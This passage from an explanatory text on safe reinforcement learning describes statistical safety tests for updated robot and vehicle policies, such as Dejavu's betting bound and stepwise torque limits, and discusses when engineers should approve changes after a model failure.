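The bound comes from a series of imaginary bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each run that the cost will be below the limit. If the true average cost is at or above the limit, the bets don't make money on average, and the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 1 per cent, the test accepts the policy only after the money has grown a hundredfold. Engineers can check the result after every batch of data without increasing the chance of accepting an unsafe policy, which they couldn't do with an ordinary confidence bound.

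Repeated updates add to the risk of accepting an unsafe policy. If each test had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the bound on the total risk would reach 100 per cent after 100 tests. Dejavu instead fixes the total risk allowed and divides it among all future tests in shrinking shares. When a policy passes its test, that test's share goes to later tests. In their experiments, Tangri and Calliess allowed a 7.5 per cent risk across all tests and 2.5 per cent for the first policy being unsafe. The chance of ever using an unsafe policy was therefore at most 10 per cent, however many updates followed.

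A poor simulator doesn't invalidate this guarantee. It produces worse candidates, which need more data or never pass. The guarantee does depend on other conditions:

- The first policy must be safe in the real environment.
- The runs must be independent, and the environment must not change.
- The old policy must sometimes take the actions the new one would take.
- Engineers must not use the test data to train or choose the new policy.

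The first two conditions may no longer hold after a model alarm. If the road has become slippery, the old policy may no longer be safe, and data from dry roads don't describe the new conditions. Engineers would first have to establish a safe policy for slippery roads, probably a slow one, and collect new data with it.

The third condition limits how far each update can go. For example, a safety filter that always brakes at 30 m provides no data about braking at 25 m. The weights also multiply over a run, so if the new policy makes every recorded action 10 per cent more likely, a 100-step run gets a weight of about 13,800. A few such runs would dominate the estimate. Dejavu therefore trains each candidate to stay close to the old policy and caps the weights. If the real weights exceed the cap, a policy can look safer than it is.

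Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on a simulated running robot, a navigation task and a small icy grid, with 20 training runs per task. A second, deliberately optimistic simulator produced the candidates. Dejavu met its guaranteed safety level in all three tasks. An older method with a similar test was also safe but hardly ever improved its policy. SPiDR was safe too and used no data from the target environment, but it earned less reward and needed a penalty tuned for each task. A method that learned directly in the target environment earned the most reward but often broke the cost limit.

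These experiments support the statistics but don't show how much data a real machine would need. Dejavu was allowed 10 million steps in two of the tasks, which would take about 280 hours at ten steps per second. The guarantee, like the budget in a constrained MDP, limits only the average cost.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that lets a system learn while it operates. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or existing data. It tries actions that might earn more reward, but returns to the cautious policy when its learned models predict too much risk. The researchers prove that SOOPER stays safe with high probability throughout learning and eventually finds the best policy, and they also tested it on real hardware. As with Dejavu, the cautious policy has to be safe in the environment where learning takes place.

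### Raising the limits in steps

A corrected policy doesn't have to return to full power at once. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, proposed that a robot arm should start with weak motors and earn the right to use more force. They assume that the worst damage from an unsafe movement is proportional to the torque, or turning force, that the motors may apply. The limit on expected damage is then

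p × T ≤ D,

where p is the fraction of time steps that are unsafe, T is the torque limit and D is the damage allowed.

After each batch of runs, the algorithm measures p and adds an allowance for how much p might rise in the next batch as the torque limit and the policy change. It then sets the torque limit T to D divided by this predicted rate. With D at 0.5, a predicted rate of 50 per cent gives a limit of 1 newton metre, and 25 per cent gives 2. The limit can rise by at most 5 per cent per batch, but it can fall by more if the robot becomes less safe.

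In simulation, the arm started with 0.1 newton metres of torque and could go up to 3. Reaching full torque took at least 70 batches of 50 seconds each, or about an hour of movement. The method kept expected damage below the limit in the main test, while an arm that started at full torque exceeded it. Leaving out either part of the allowance also led to violations. In some further trials, the measured damage exceeded the limit because each batch was small.

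Held and colleagues then tested a real PR2 robot that had to swirl a cup of almonds without spilling them. With torque limits, it spilled an average of 7.8 almonds over about eight minutes of operation, compared with 18.2 without them. The real arm had more friction than the simulated one, so they had to start the torque limit at 1.8 newton metres, with D set to 1.3. At that setting, the first batch was within the damage limit only if less than 72 per cent of its steps were unsafe. In simulation, the starting torque limit had been low enough to meet the damage limit even if every step was unsafe.

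A car would need a limit on speed instead of braking force, because weaker braking makes a car more dangerous. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so going from 14.1 to 20 m/s doubles it, and the acceptable rate of unsafe events would halve. Raising the speed limit by at most 5 per cent at a time would take eight steps.

Good results at one speed don't necessarily justify moving to the next, since the car may have braked only gently. Each step should require both a low rate of unsafe events and evidence about the assumption that failed, such as data from hard stops on wet roads.

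### Who approves the change

No proof can confirm that the new equations describe the road, so someone has to judge whether they do. These methods leave different parts of that judgement to people. With µlearning, people can review every model before deployment, but afterwards the system removes models by itself. The system in the mine rewrites its rules without human approval, but a person can read the changes. With Dejavu, people choose the cost limit and the acceptable chance of error, and the decision follows from the test result.

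*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* applied a stricter rule to physical tests, running only policies that already had a mathematical certificate or had passed statistical verification. It also proposes the size of a policy's safe operating region as a measure of readiness, because policies with larger regions transferred better to a real pole-balancing cart and quadrotor. A large region is a useful minimum requirement, but a region computed in a simulator can be large even if the simulator omits a hazard.

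It is reasonable to let the system tighten its own limits immediately but require approval before it relaxes them, because an unnecessary speed limit usually causes delay, while an unjustified increase can cause a crash. The system could still relax a limit automatically if reviewers had approved both models and the test that chooses between them. A person who didn't design the change should review new equations, new variables and weaker guarantees, since the team that overlooked the truck could overlook it again. The decision to weaken a guarantee also concerns who may be harmed, which engineers can't settle by measurement.

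Approval matters more for a fleet, because one mistake reaches every car that receives the update. Releasing a change to a few cars first limits the harm, provided those cars encounter the conditions that caused the original failure.

The approver should also ask engineers to replay that failure in the corrected model. Suppose a truck hit the car from behind. If the car stops safely in the replay, the model still lacks whatever caused the collision, and changing the model's brake parameter won't fix that.
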